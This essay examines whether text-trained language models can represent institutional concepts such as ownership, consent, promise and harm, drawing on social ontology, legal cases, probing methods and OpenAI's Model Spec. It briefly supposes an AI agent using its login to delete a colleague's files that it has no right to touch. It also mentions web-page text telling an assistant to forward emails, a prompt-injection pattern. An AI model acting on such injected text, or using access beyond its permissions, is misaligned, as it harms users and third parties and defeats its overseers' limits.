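# Can AI models learn institutional concepts such as consent, ownership, promise and harm?

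## Institutional kinds, alignment targets and model representations

Consent, ownership and promise are institutional concepts. They concern the standing that people, things and acts have under rules or practices that a community accepts, and that standing can't be observed directly. Suppose Ana takes a blue bicycle from a rack outside a railway station. If it belongs to Ben and he knows nothing about it, she is stealing it. If he told her she could have it until Friday, she is borrowing it. She might also have bought it from him last night, or be taking back her own stolen bicycle. A camera above the rack would record the same film in every case. The cases differ because of earlier events elsewhere, such as a conversation or a payment, and those events matter only because people where Ana lives accept rules about who owns what. Developers of AI systems want their systems to respect such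 standings, but whether a system that learns mainly from text can do so is an open question.

Social ontology, the philosophical study of what social things are, supplies the vocabulary for this question. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) distinguished brute facts, which can exist without human institutions, from institutional facts, which cannot. Mount Everest has snow near its summit whatever anyone thinks about it, but a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only where the institution of money exists. If Ana is holding the handlebars of Ben's bicycle, her grip is a brute fact and his ownership is an institutional one. Searle also gives the example of a beer served in a Paris café. The beer belonged to the restaurant, not to the waiter who brings it. The restaurant's owner holds a licence from the French state, and the customer owes the listed price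 even if he never looks at the list. A description in terms of physics and chemistry would leave out the ownership, the licence and the debt.

On this account, constitutive rules turn brute facts into institutional ones. A constitutive rule creates the thing it governs, whereas a rule about which side of the road to cycle on regulates something people could do without the rule. Searle's later lecture *Human Social Reality and Language* gives the general form of a constitutive rule as "X counts as Y in context C". Uttering certain words counts as making a promise, and handing over the agreed sum counts as buying a bicycle. Y is a status, the standing that a thing, person or act has under the rule, and it carries deontic powers (rights, duties, permissions and authority). If Ben owns the bicycle, he may lend it or sell it, and Ana has a duty to leave it alone unless he lets her take it. Searle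 adds that these powers give people reasons that do not depend on what they feel like doing. If Ana has promised to return the bicycle on Friday, she has a reason to do so even if she would rather keep it.

An institutional kind, such as money, legal title or marriage, is a category whose members belong to it because of accepted rules or practices. A functional kind groups things by what they do, whatever they look like or are made of. Anything that stops people from riding off with a bicycle is a lock, whether it is a steel chain or a bolt in the frame. It remains a lock even if nobody recognises it as one, whereas a banknote that nobody recognised would stop working as money. Harm may not be institutional, since a broken leg is bad for the injured person under any legal code. On some accounts, promise and ownership are not institutional either.

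The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) distinguishes the membership conditions of a social category from its anchors, the facts that establish those conditions. For example, a signed bill of sale may make Ana the owner of a bicycle by satisfying a membership condition for ownership. The anchors are the facts that make a signed bill of sale sufficient where she lives, such as a statute or a settled practice. One country might count Ana as the owner as soon as she and the seller, Ben, agree on a price, while its neighbour might require him to hand the bicycle over first. If they had agreed on a price but Ben still had the bicycle, Ana would own it in the first country and Ben would own it in the second. A system that had learned the first country's conditions as if they held everywhere would misidentify the owner in the second.

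No one can write out in full the conditions for an institutional status such as owing money. In *On Brute Facts*, Anscombe (1958) considered a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer, receives them and gets a bill. Ordinarily that is all there is to owing the grocer money. But if the two were acting in an amateur film, there was no sale, even if the customer later eats the potatoes. Anscombe argued that a complete list of such exceptions is impossible, because one can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the significance of the last one. People manage without a list by taking the ordinary facts as enough unless something gives them a reason to look further. This is a demanding standard for a machine, which would have to be right in the ordinary case without checking everything and still respond to the one odd fact that changes the status.

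### What developers want, in their own words

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses institutional concepts throughout its published aims. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their authority. OpenAI's root rules come first, then its system-level rules, then the instructions of developers who build on the model, then those of users. Text that the model finds on a web page has no authority unless someone with authority delegates it. The same words, "Forward these emails", therefore count as an instruction when the user gives them and as data when they appear on a page the user wanted summarised, which closely fits the formula "X counts as Y in context C".

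The same document required a model to respect intellectual property rights and to stay within a scope of action agreed with the user, even where stepping outside it seemed to be in the user's interest. It also ruled out high-risk activities such as hacking unless "explicitly authorized". In a sample conversation that tests the concept of permission, a developer tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. A user then asks for a whole book, and OpenAI wants the model to decline. The developer has used words that normally give permission, but does not have the right to let the model reproduce the book.

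OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It rests on five values, including minimising harm, and adds principles on social norms, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the chain of command stayed much the same, and quotes a passage central to consent. It says that a model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but should not treat its forecast of a decision as a decision the user has made. Similarly, Ben might happily have lent Ana the bicycle if she had asked, but she is not borrowing it, because she did not ask. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives the general reason for the change, which is that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge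 well in situations their instructions don't cover. KIberblick notes that OpenAI concedes the models it has in use do not yet fully meet these aims.

A system could seem to meet such aims while having learned only a surface cue, meaning wording or an appearance that usually accompanies a status but does not establish it. A ticked box is a surface cue for consent. People often consent by ticking a box, but a child can tick one too, as can someone who has no real choice or has stopped reading. OpenAI warned in the 2025 document that asking users to approve every trivial step could train them to approve everything automatically. A system that equated a tick with consent would treat those automatic approvals as consent to things users had not considered. It would also miss the consent of a friend who says "go on, take it" without ticking a box.

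Possession is a surface cue for ownership, but the two can differ. If Ben stole Ana's bicycle, a system that equated them would treat Ben as the owner and Ana as no longer owning it. An AI agent that tidies a user's folders can make the same mistake by treating a colleague's files there as the user's.

Older systems have failed in a similar way. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because, on their account, it had no concept of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. They argue that people and machines must share concepts before anyone can hope to align their values. Ownership may be harder to learn than these concepts because, unlike a wolf or a pedestrian, it may not be visible in the picture at all. Such errors are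 also hard to detect, because cue and status agree in nearly all everyday cases, so a system that follows the cue will score highly on tests drawn from them. The cue and the status differ when someone is cheating or under pressure, which is when people most need the system to get the status right.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on conversations and other tasks, so that it behaves as an assistant and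 doesn't just continue the text it is given.

A good next word after "Ana had paid Ben for the bicycle the night before, so when she wheeled it away it was already" is "hers". A model could predict this by tracking who owns the bicycle, or because "paid for" and "hers" often appear close together. Training rewards either method, and in most text both produce the same word. Researchers therefore often can't tell from the output alone which method the model used, which is one reason they examine its internal representations.

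The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list for each token from that token's current list and the lists for earlier tokens. By the later layers, the list for "it" can hold information about the bicycle and the payment as well as about the word "it". These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input, so any trace of Ana being the owner in this story would have to be in the activations.

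A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They might run the model on thousands of short stories, label each story by whether Ana had permission to take the bicycle, and train the probe to distinguish the two groups. If the probe then succeeds on new stories, the activations contain information that correlates with permission. The probe may still be relying on a word such as "borrowed". Researchers control for this with minimal pairs, which are passages with almost identical wording that differ in one fact that changes the status. "Ana took the bicycle after Ben said she could" and "Ana took the bicycle before Ben said she could" are such a pair, because neither "before" nor "after" is associated with permission in general.

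A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, which may contain millions. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages in which it is active. A feature that is active in stories of stolen bicycles and stolen paintings might be named "theft". The name is the researchers' guess, and the feature may track the vocabulary of crime reports more closely than theft itself.

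Neither tool shows that the model uses the information it carries. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the activations while the model is running and observe the effect on its output. They could take activations from the "after" story, insert them into a run on the "before" story, and ask whether Ana had permission. If the answer switches from no to yes, it depends on the activations they moved. Similarly, Rane and colleagues argue that a close match between a model's internal geometry and that of people or other models is a clue to shared concepts, but does not guarantee that the model uses them as people do.

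### Carrying information, using it and holding a status

A model can carry information about a status without using it. A probe might be able to tell from an agent's activations that a file belongs to a colleague, but the agent might still delete the file because its choice of action didn't depend on those activations. Here, an internal state counts as a representation of something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses the state because it carries that information.

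Whether a model can learn about consent, ownership, promise and harm depends on whether it can carry and use information about them. Whether it can itself hold a legal or moral status is a separate question. When a chatbot writes "I promise to remind you on Friday", one can ask whether anybody is now under an obligation, and if so whether it is the chatbot, the company that runs it or the user who relied on it. The answer does not follow from how well the model represents promises. A land registry's database may accurately record who owns every plot in a district, and officials may use it daily, but the database owns no land. Conversely, a newborn can inherit a house without any idea of what ownership is.

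There are three main views on whether models that learn from text can represent institutional kinds. The first is that text cannot convey these kinds because it lacks referential grounding, the connection between words or internal states and the things in the world they are about. The second is that text can convey them, and the third is that different learners converge on the same concepts even when they learn from different material. The views differ on five questions: whether models judge cases as people do, whether internal measurements detect the kind or only the words usually used to describe it, whether models can apply institutional rules they have never seen, whether they act on the rights and permissions they recognise, and what would count as success when societies disagree or change their rules.

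## What makes something owned, promised, consented to or harmful

What a model would have to learn about ownership depends on what ownership is. If a bicycle belongs to Ben because his neighbours believe it does, the model has to learn what they believe, but if it belongs to him under a statute that none of them has read, their beliefs could mislead it. Philosophers disagree about how much statuses like ownership depend on what people think, and some deny that promises, consent or harm depend on accepted rules at all.

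### From acceptance to duties

Searle starts with two abilities that people share with other animals. Both can act together and give objects a function, as beavers do when they build a dam. A dam works because of its shape and weight. But people also give objects what Searle calls status functions, which the objects could not perform through their physical features alone. A twenty-euro note, for example, buys lunch only as long as people accept it as money.

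Ben's ownership works the same way. People in his town accept a rule that paying a seller the agreed price makes the buyer the owner, so once Ben has paid, he has the deontic powers of an owner.

One status can build on another. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, the promise counts as entering a contract, and a contract of the right sort counts as getting married. Statuses also form networks. Searle's university pays his salary into a bank account, from which he pays his taxes, and the university, the account and the taxes all exist because people accept them. A learner could therefore hardly acquire one institutional concept on its own. To understand what Ben gained by paying, it would also need some grasp of money and sales.

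A statement is supposed to match the world, while an order or a promise is supposed to make the world match the words. A declaration does both at once. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", she ends the meeting by describing it as over. Searle claims that people create and maintain all institutional facts through representations with this structure. He points out that the Russian revolutionaries wanted everyone to say "comrade" because the old forms of address helped to maintain the old ranks. He also thinks that a tribe could have language without money or private property, but not the reverse. If he is right, institutions leave traces in what people write, which is one reason to expect that a model could learn them from text.

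The declaration need not be explicit. If a group of friends keep saying they should wait for Sally before deciding anything, they are treating her as the boss, even though nobody appointed her and they have no rule about who the boss is. Some statuses also have no physical object to attach to. Most money, for example, exists only as entries in banks' records. A learner that looked only for formal announcements or labelled objects would miss many statuses.

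### Owners whom nobody recognises

The philosopher Barry Smith argued that a whole community can be wrong about a status such as ownership, which seems to conflict with the idea that acceptance creates statuses. In *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations*, Almäng discusses Smith's case of a man who possesses property that isn't his and has destroyed or altered all the documents that would show it. The authorities and all his fellow citizens take him for the owner, but somebody else owns the property, and she may not know it herself. In another of Smith's cases, a forger floods Albania with fake dollars that everyone there accepts, but they remain fakes. Almäng adds that a genuine but damaged dollar remains a dollar even if Albanians reject it as a forgery.

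Searle answered that people collectively accept the criteria for being a dollar, and the forgeries don't meet them. So a community has to accept the general rule, but it can be wrong about any particular note or house. Almäng thinks this is broadly right but too coarse. In his version, people accept something of the form "an object which is a K is an S in C", where K is a condition, S a status and C a context. Anything that meets the condition has the status, whether or not anyone has noticed, but people's beliefs about a particular object determine what its holder can actually do with it. The forged dollar buys bread in Albania and the genuine one doesn't, although only the genuine one entitles its holder to pay with it. Similarly, an AI agent's login may let it delete a colleague's files even though the agent has no right to.

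Almäng allows some exceptions. He says Pinochet became president of Chile in 1974 because people widely took him to be president, rather than because he met a condition in a legal code. In a wedding, the condition itself requires the partners to recognize each other and an official to recognize them as a couple. But ownership and money usually follow the general pattern, so a model that learned only whom people call the owner would have learned the wrong thing.

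The essay *Institutional Externalism* takes the argument further with an imagined match. Team A beats team B 3–1, but a drug-induced flashback to last year's match makes everyone in the stadium believe that B won. When the truth came out, people would correct the record, and nobody would think the result had changed. The essay also points out that few people know what they agreed to in their last software update, or what powers a chief executive has. Their beliefs are too vague to determine such detailed rights and duties. On this view, people share a general willingness to defer to laws, contracts and other documents produced by an established procedure, and those documents supply the detail.

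The essay limits this to institutional settings. If two friends write down a promise of 5 euros and the computer prints 500, the debt is still 5 euros. If the same mistake happened in a formal procedure, they would have to take a further step to correct the document. People still have to accept the procedure, but most of the details don't depend on what they have in mind. A model that has read a contract may therefore know more about the parties' rights than they do.

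### Land on Mer

A court sometimes has to decide which community's rules settle who owns something. Brian Epstein's *Social Ontology* (2025) opens with such a case. Eddie Mabo and other members of the Meriam people claimed title to land on Mer, a Torres Strait island that Queensland had annexed in 1879. Queensland replied that native title had never existed there and that, if it had, later legislation had removed it.

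*Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the High Court of Australia's 1992 decision, describes how the islanders held their land. They had no surveys and marked boundaries with particular trees or mounds of rock. A visiting captain reported in 1882 that plots passed from father to son and that the owners refused to sell at any price. The judge who made the findings of fact concluded that the islanders apparently had no concept of public ownership, since they regarded all the land as belonging to individuals or groups. Six of the seven High Court judges held that Australian common law recognises a form of native title, which follows the laws or customs of the people who hold it.

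Epstein illustrates the difference between membership conditions and anchors with Samuel von Pufendorf's 1672 account of property. Pufendorf noted that if a hunter catches a wild animal on someone else's land, some societies give it to the hunter and others to the landowner, so their membership conditions for owning the animal differ. He thought these conditions rest on agreements, often tacit, together with a grant from God. The agreements and the grant are the anchors. Epstein distinguishes both conditions and anchors from the causes of the agreements. For example, having warships led nations to make pacts about who controlled parts of the sea, but only the pacts made those parts theirs.

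On Mer, inheriting a garden plot from one's father might be a membership condition for owning it, while the anchors include the Meriam customs that make inheritance sufficient and, for Australian courts, the common law's recognition of those customs. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission (2015), native title originates in traditional laws and customs, and the common law only recognises it. Under the leading judgment in *Mabo*, the foundation of a people's native title disappears if they no longer acknowledge their traditional law in any real way. A man could then inherit his plot exactly as his grandfather did and still have no native title to it, because one of the anchors would be gone.

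Some philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer and Francesco Guala, doubt that the line between anchors and conditions is sharp. Epstein has defended a sharp line elsewhere but stays neutral in this book, and argues that it helps to ask the two questions separately either way. For example, Almäng describes how three people might claim the same house in Germany after unification: one who fled the Nazis, one who bought it from the Nazi government and later left for the West, and one who owned it under communism. Each met the conditions of a different legal system. Someone who knew everything that had happened to the house still couldn't tell who owned it without knowing which system's rules now applied.

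### Why people keep following the rule

A forgotten agreement would not obviously bind anyone, so Guala looks to incentives to explain why people keep following rules. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to ride the only bicycle in a village. Each can claim it or yield. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 3 points. If only one claims it, that person gains 4 points and the other gets nothing. If both yield, neither gets anything. Now suppose both follow the rule "if you locked it up last, claim it; otherwise yield". When Ben locked it up last, Ana gets 0 by yielding and would lose 3 by claiming. When she locked it up last, she gains 4 by claiming and would get 0 by yielding. The same is true of Ben, so neither can gain by breaking the rule while the other keeps it.

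Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because both players tie their actions to a shared signal, here who locked up the bicycle. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) show that each player in such an equilibrium follows a rule like "if X then do Y". They argue that constitutive rules can be derived from such rules by adding new terms. The villagers could introduce the word "owner" for whoever last locked up the bicycle, and then say that owners may ride and others must not. Saying that Ben counts as the owner would be shorthand for what everyone is to do. Searle has rejected this reduction because he thinks games and ordinary rules of conduct are not enough to explain what an institution is.

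If Guala is right, a learner could acquire the substance of ownership by learning who gives way to whom, and would need the word only for convenience. If Searle is right, it would also have to learn that people treat the owner's standing as a reason in itself. Guala's view also implies that a statute nobody has an incentive to follow is hardly an institution, so a learner that had read only statutes would overestimate how many rules are in force. The village could have run just as smoothly on a rule that favoured the older rider, so there is no reason to expect every society to arrive at the same rule.

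### Ownership

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations between people. If Ben owns a bicycle, he has a claim against Ana that she leave it alone, which is the same as her owing him a duty to do so. He has a liberty to ride it, meaning that he owes nobody a duty not to. He has a power to change these relations by selling or lending the bicycle. He also has an immunity, because Ana cannot sell it without his permission.

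A person can hold some of the rights in the ownership bundle without holding the others. If Ben lends Ana the bicycle until Friday, she gains the liberty to ride it but not the power to sell it. If he gives it to his young daughter, she may own it while her parents decide who can borrow it. A model that stored ownership as a single tag on the bicycle could not represent either arrangement.

*Property's Boundaries* (Toomey, 2023) traces the idea that ownership is only such a bundle to the Legal Realists of the early twentieth century, who drew on Jeremy Bentham's remark that property and law are born and die together. On this view, lawmakers assembled the bundle to serve social ends and could have assembled it differently. Toomey disagrees and sets out three ways ownership could exist outside the law. It might be real independently of human minds, as the philosopher Adolf Reinach held when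 he said that Robinson Crusoe owns the things he makes on his island. It might be a category built into human psychology. Or it might be a social practice like dating, which English speakers can tell apart from marriage even though no statute defines it.

The most concrete evidence comes from psychology. Toomey cites studies in which children as young as two understood that owners control their things and may exclude others. He also cites linguists who find a word for "mine" in every language, and anthropologists who find some understanding of ownership in every culture. Epstein, by contrast, writes that some societies have no category of property at all. Toomey and Epstein may mean different things by property, since a two-year-old can understand something about ownership without knowing what a mortgage is. Even an inborn sense of "mine" would not settle whether Ana owns a bicycle she has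 agreed to buy but hasn't collected. Most plausibly, a simple concept of ownership develops early, and local rules supply most of the conditions for owning something.

Toomey takes ownership to be absolute control, and concludes that people can own cells and organs but not genetic information, because anyone can in principle have access to it. This test is for what can be owned, and it can't also identify the owner. A thief who keeps Ben's bicycle in a locked shed has complete physical control of it, but Ben still owns it.

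### Consent

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. In Hohfeld's terms, that person exercises a power. When Ben tells Ana that she may take the bicycle, he releases her from her duty to him not to take it. He doesn't release Carl from the same duty or give Ana permission to repaint the bicycle. He can usually change his mind, although perhaps not while she is halfway across town. Consent therefore has a giver, a recipient, an act it covers and a period during which it holds, and a record containing only "consent: yes" omits most of this.

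Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or something a person has to communicate. If Ben has privately decided that Ana may have the bicycle but hasn't told her, he has consented on the first view but not on the second. On both views, Ana doesn't have his consent just because she correctly guesses that he would agree.

Missing or false information, a lack of capacity, or a lack of freedom can each defeat apparent consent. If Ana says she needs the bicycle to visit her mother but means to sell it for parts, Ben has not agreed to what she is doing. A lie about something he doesn't care about, such as which café she will stop at, would make no difference. A six-year-old has the capacity to agree to lend a friend a crayon but not to sell the family car, and a delirious man may lack the capacity for either. If Ana threatens to hurt Ben unless he hands over the key, he isn't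 free to refuse, so his "yes" doesn't count as consent. The case is harder if she is his employer and merely asks, because he may feel that he can't refuse even though she hasn't threatened him.

The law can treat consent and ownership separately. In a 1990 case that Toomey discusses, researchers used a patient's spleen without his consent. The Supreme Court of California rejected his claim that they had taken his property, but allowed his claim for breach of informed consent to proceed. A system that checked only for ownership would have missed the consent claim.

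Institutions set some parts of consent, such as the age at which a person can sign a contract. But two strangers who share no laws can still tell whether one has waved the other through a gate, so the core of consent may not depend on any institution.

### Promise

David Hume held that promises are a human invention. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* he describes two farmers whose corn will ripen on different days. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but whoever helps first cannot be sure the other will return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their crops. People solve this problem by adopting a form of words, "I promise", and distrusting anyone who uses it and then does not keep the promise. Hume argued that no act of mind could create an obligation without this convention.

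John Rawls argued in his 1955 paper "Two Concepts of Rules" that nobody can make a promise outside the practice of promising, just as nobody can steal a base outside the game of baseball. In *A Theory of Justice* he added that people who use a just practice for their own ends owe it to the other participants to do their share. If Ana promises to return the bicycle on Friday but doesn't, she is taking advantage of a practice that other people keep going.

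T. M. Scanlon objected that this account has Ana wronging the general public, when the person she has let down is Ben. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he explains her obligation without relying on a practice of promising. Ana knows that Ben wants to be sure of having his bicycle on Friday. She deliberately leads him to expect it in order to give him that assurance, and he knows this. She must then return it unless he releases her or she has some special justification. Two hunters from different peoples, with no shared custom of promising, could bind themselves in this way by gesturing across a river.

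Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, among others, worry that Scanlon's account is circular. Ben can reasonably expect the bicycle back only if Ana has a reason to return it, but on Scanlon's account her reason comes from his expectation. A practice would break the circle by giving her a reason that doesn't depend on what Ben expects. Scanlon's case remains strong where people give assurances without saying "I promise". If Ana says "You'll have it on Friday, count on it", most people would hold her to it, so on either theory a model that recognized promises only by the word "promise" would be relying on a surface cue. It would also need information about the local practice if Hume and Rawls are right, or about what each person knew and intended if Scanlon is.

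What someone promised can differ from what the parties later remember. In an example from *Institutional Externalism*, one person promises another a trip to the cinema, and the next day the other recalls a promise of dinner at an expensive French restaurant. It seems clear that one of them is right. The essay allows that a promise nobody else heard may lapse if the two cannot agree on it, but if they have adopted a written record as binding, the record can determine what was promised even if both have forgotten.

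### Harm

The most widely discussed definition of harm is counterfactual. An event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, and the size of the harm is the difference in well-being. If Ana slashes Ben's tyre and he misses a job interview, we compare how well off he is with how well off he would have been if his tyre had stayed intact.

If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, it is often unclear what to compare with. Suppose Ana slashes Ben's tyre, but Carl was waiting behind a tree and would have slashed it a minute later if she hadn't. Ben is then no worse off because of what Ana did, so the definition implies that she didn't harm him, which is hard to believe. The definition also seems to count too much as harm. If Carl thinks of giving Ben a new bicycle and decides against it, Ben is worse off than he would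 have been, but few people would say that Carl harmed him.

One could instead compare Ben with how he was before the event, or with the state he had a right to be in. The first comparison gives the same result for a doctor who withholds a drug as for one who has no drug to give, because in both cases the patient ends up worse than before. The second makes harm depend on rights. Suppose Ben stole the bicycle in his shed from Ana, and she takes it back. On the counterfactual account she harmed him, because he is worse off than if she had left it there. On the entitlement account she didn't, because he had no right to it. In *Harm to Others*, Joel Feinberg dealt with such cases by treating the harms that matter to the criminal law as setbacks to a person's interests that also wrong him.

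Harm is a functional kind, not an institutional one. A broken leg, an infection and a cruel lie have no material or appearance in common, but we group them by what they do to somebody's life. Harm is also a normative kind, because people have to judge what makes a life go worse and what to compare it with. They can judge badly, and accepting a rule that a broken leg is harmless wouldn't make it so. Some harms depend on institutions. Cancelling a person's residence permit hurts him only where officials ask for permits, but even then the harm is what happens to him when he can't produce one.

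### Five requirements for a representation

The accounts above imply five requirements that an internal state would have to meet to represent ownership, consent or promise rather than a surface cue. The list is an inference, since none of these philosophers gave it or set out to say what a machine must track. In each case, Ana is wheeling the blue bicycle away from the station.

1. The status can change while the appearance stays the same, and the reverse. Ana may be a thief, a borrower or the owner in exactly the same film. Conversely, if Ben paints the bicycle red, replaces both wheels and leaves it in another town, it is still his. A representation has to differ across the scenes that look alike and stay the same across the ones that don't.

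2. The status depends on the rule in force. Suppose Ana bought the bicycle in good faith from Carl, who had stolen it from Ben. In England a thief generally has no title to pass on, so it is still Ben's. In Italy a buyer who takes delivery in good faith can become the owner even though the seller wasn't. A model needs to know where the sale took place, and to change its answer when the place changes.

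3. The status depends on history. Whether Ana is the owner may turn on a payment last night or a theft two years ago, neither of which has left a mark on the bicycle. The order of events matters too. If Ben sold it to her on Monday and to Carl on Tuesday, he may have had nothing left to sell to Carl. A list of the people who paid for it, without dates, would not be enough.

4. The status has consequences in rights and duties. If Ana has borrowed the bicycle until Friday, she may ride it, must bring it back and can't sell it. If she has bought it, she may still ride it, but she no longer has to bring it back and she is free to sell it. A model that labels her a borrower but advises her to advertise the bicycle for sale has the word without the status.

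5. Facts that nobody has noticed can defeat the status. Ben said she could take it, but the bicycle was his sister's, or Ana had lied about why she wanted it. As Anscombe argued, nobody can list every such fact in advance. A model should therefore take Ben's word in the ordinary case, and withdraw its answer when one of these facts comes to light. It should also conclude that Ana never had valid permission, and not that she lost it at the moment someone found out.

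Harm meets these requirements only in part. If Ana rides into Ben and breaks his leg, he is hurt whether they are in Italy or England, so a model could represent that harm well without knowing either country's law. If Scanlon is right, much the same is true of her promise to return the bicycle, although the model would still have to track what she led Ben to expect. Success with harm or simple promises would therefore be weak evidence that a model had learned an institutional kind. Ownership is a better test because who owns the bicycle can depend on which law applies, even when everything that happened to it is the same.

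## The view that text cannot convey institutional kinds

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a model cannot learn what words mean by learning to predict text. They define form as anything observable about language, such as ink marks, bytes or sounds, and meaning as the relation between forms and something outside language, namely what people intend to communicate. Understanding an expression is working out the intention behind it. If Ana texts Ben "Is the blue one yours?", her intention concerns a particular bicycle outside a particular station. The training data might contain her message, but not the bicycle or the intention, so on this view no amount of such data would be enough.

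### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. A doesn't notice as long as they make small talk. Then she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in similar exchanges. A finds the reply meaningful because she assumes that whoever sent it meant something. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

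Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They predicted that any system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Today's chatbots answer such questions sensibly, and the commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites a study in which a model passed the Turing test by being taken for a person in conversation. Bender has not changed her mind, and the commentary quotes her and Hanna as writing in 2025 that models "only manipulate the form of language". She can also point out that today's models learn from more than form, since developers train them on people's ratings of their answers and often on images, neither of which the octopus had. The success of chatbots therefore counts against the prediction in practice but doesn't refute the argument about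 text alone.

The argument also covers institutions, because Bender and Koller include bank accounts among the things people can talk about. But *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that Bender and Koller ask whether a model understands expressions, not whether it has internal representations of things in the world. A model might contain and use information about who owns a bicycle without recovering what anyone intended to say about it.

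### "I sentence you to ten years"

Nobody could show the octopus a prison sentence the way they could show it a coconut. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) adapt the argument to institutions in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*. They accept Searle's view that institutions consist partly of language, so on their account the problem is that a model lacks the roles, obligations and accountability in which people use the words, not that it lacks sensory experience.

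Ceresa and Ceresa give the example "I sentence you to ten years". These words send a convicted defendant to prison when a judge says them in court, but not when an actor says them on stage. Their force comes from the situation, not the words themselves, and depends on who says them, with what authority, to whom and with what consequences. Ceresa and Ceresa argue that training ignores these differences, because a model learns from a judge's ruling and from a forum post about sentencing in the same way, by predicting the next token.

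They expect this to cause practical mistakes. After a fight at a school, a pupil might ask a chatbot what to do, a teacher might ask how to document the incident, and the principal might ask which punishments the district's policy permits. A system that ignored their roles could answer all three fluently and still treat the policy as optional.

But a model can learn to distinguish two things even if it learns about both by predicting tokens, because the text before a token often shows who is speaking. If a passage opens with a case number and a charge, the sentence it reports is likely to be followed by a date for an appeal. If a father in a novel sentences his daughter to ten years of washing-up, an argument is more likely to follow. A model that couldn't tell these apart would predict both passages badly, so training rewards a model for using whatever the text shows about the speaker's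 position.

A model could still rely on a surface cue, such as the formal style of court documents. Suppose a judge pronounces a sentence in the usual words but has no jurisdiction over the offence, and an appeal court later sets the sentence aside. Only a model that took the lack of jurisdiction into account would predict this unusual outcome.

Ceresa and Ceresa make a related argument about frequency. Web text is mostly commercial or social, and a network has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions for. It therefore represents frequent and useful concepts clearly and gives rare ones overlapping directions. If so, a model might represent judicial authority only faintly. They also tested this claim by measuring directions inside three models. If it is true, institutional concepts would be hard to learn from text, but not impossible.

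*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for caution about how models respond to standing. In its experiment, telling a model that its partner had a PhD and 18 years of experience made little difference to how much the model deferred. The measured asymmetry was 6%, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). Telling the model that it was a junior trainee and should give its senior partner's judgment significant weight had a larger effect. But a PhD doesn't give anyone the authority to issue orders, so the model may have been right to ignore it, and the trainee wording told the model how much to defer. Neither condition tests whether a model can work out someone's authority from facts such as an appointment.

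### Answering for what one says

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) doubts that adding images to the training data would solve the problem. If Ana says "There is a tiger", she ought to believe that there is one, and therefore that there is an animal. She also ought to be able to justify her claim if Ben objects that the animal has spots and must be a leopard. Ben can also challenge the norm itself by asking who decided that people should talk that way. Schlangen calls this norm participation, in which people treat norms as reasons that they can give, ask for and dispute. He argues that training a model to match labelled examples produces only norm conformance, which is behaving as the norms require.

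Schlangen disputes the reply that a model that conformed perfectly to the norms would be indistinguishable from a participant, because it assumes that there is a single correct set of norms and that the data already contain it. People often argue about what the norms should be. In 1893 the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit. A system that had learned the usual label from older texts could not have settled that dispute, because the parties were arguing about which label the law should use.

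He also argues that somebody has to answer for a system's statements. If a system mislabels Ben's bicycle as abandoned and the council scraps it, Ben needs someone to complain to. The organisation that deployed the system has to take responsibility, because the system cannot "suffer the consequences". Schlangen allows that a system would come closer to participating if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to correction.

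Researchers can measure responses to correction. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook, a public forum where AI agents talk to one another, with five similar communities on Reddit. They looked for comments that challenged an earlier comment, for example by asking for a source, and checked whether the earlier commenter came back. The earlier commenter returned in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook.

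Zhang and colleagues attribute these figures to the platform rather than to an inability of models to take part in norms. The few agents that did return often made substantive corrections. In a controlled test, notifying an agent that someone had replied was not enough; it had to see the text of the criticism. The study therefore describes one forum in early 2026, and the agents' failure to return there is not evidence that they could not have understood the objection.

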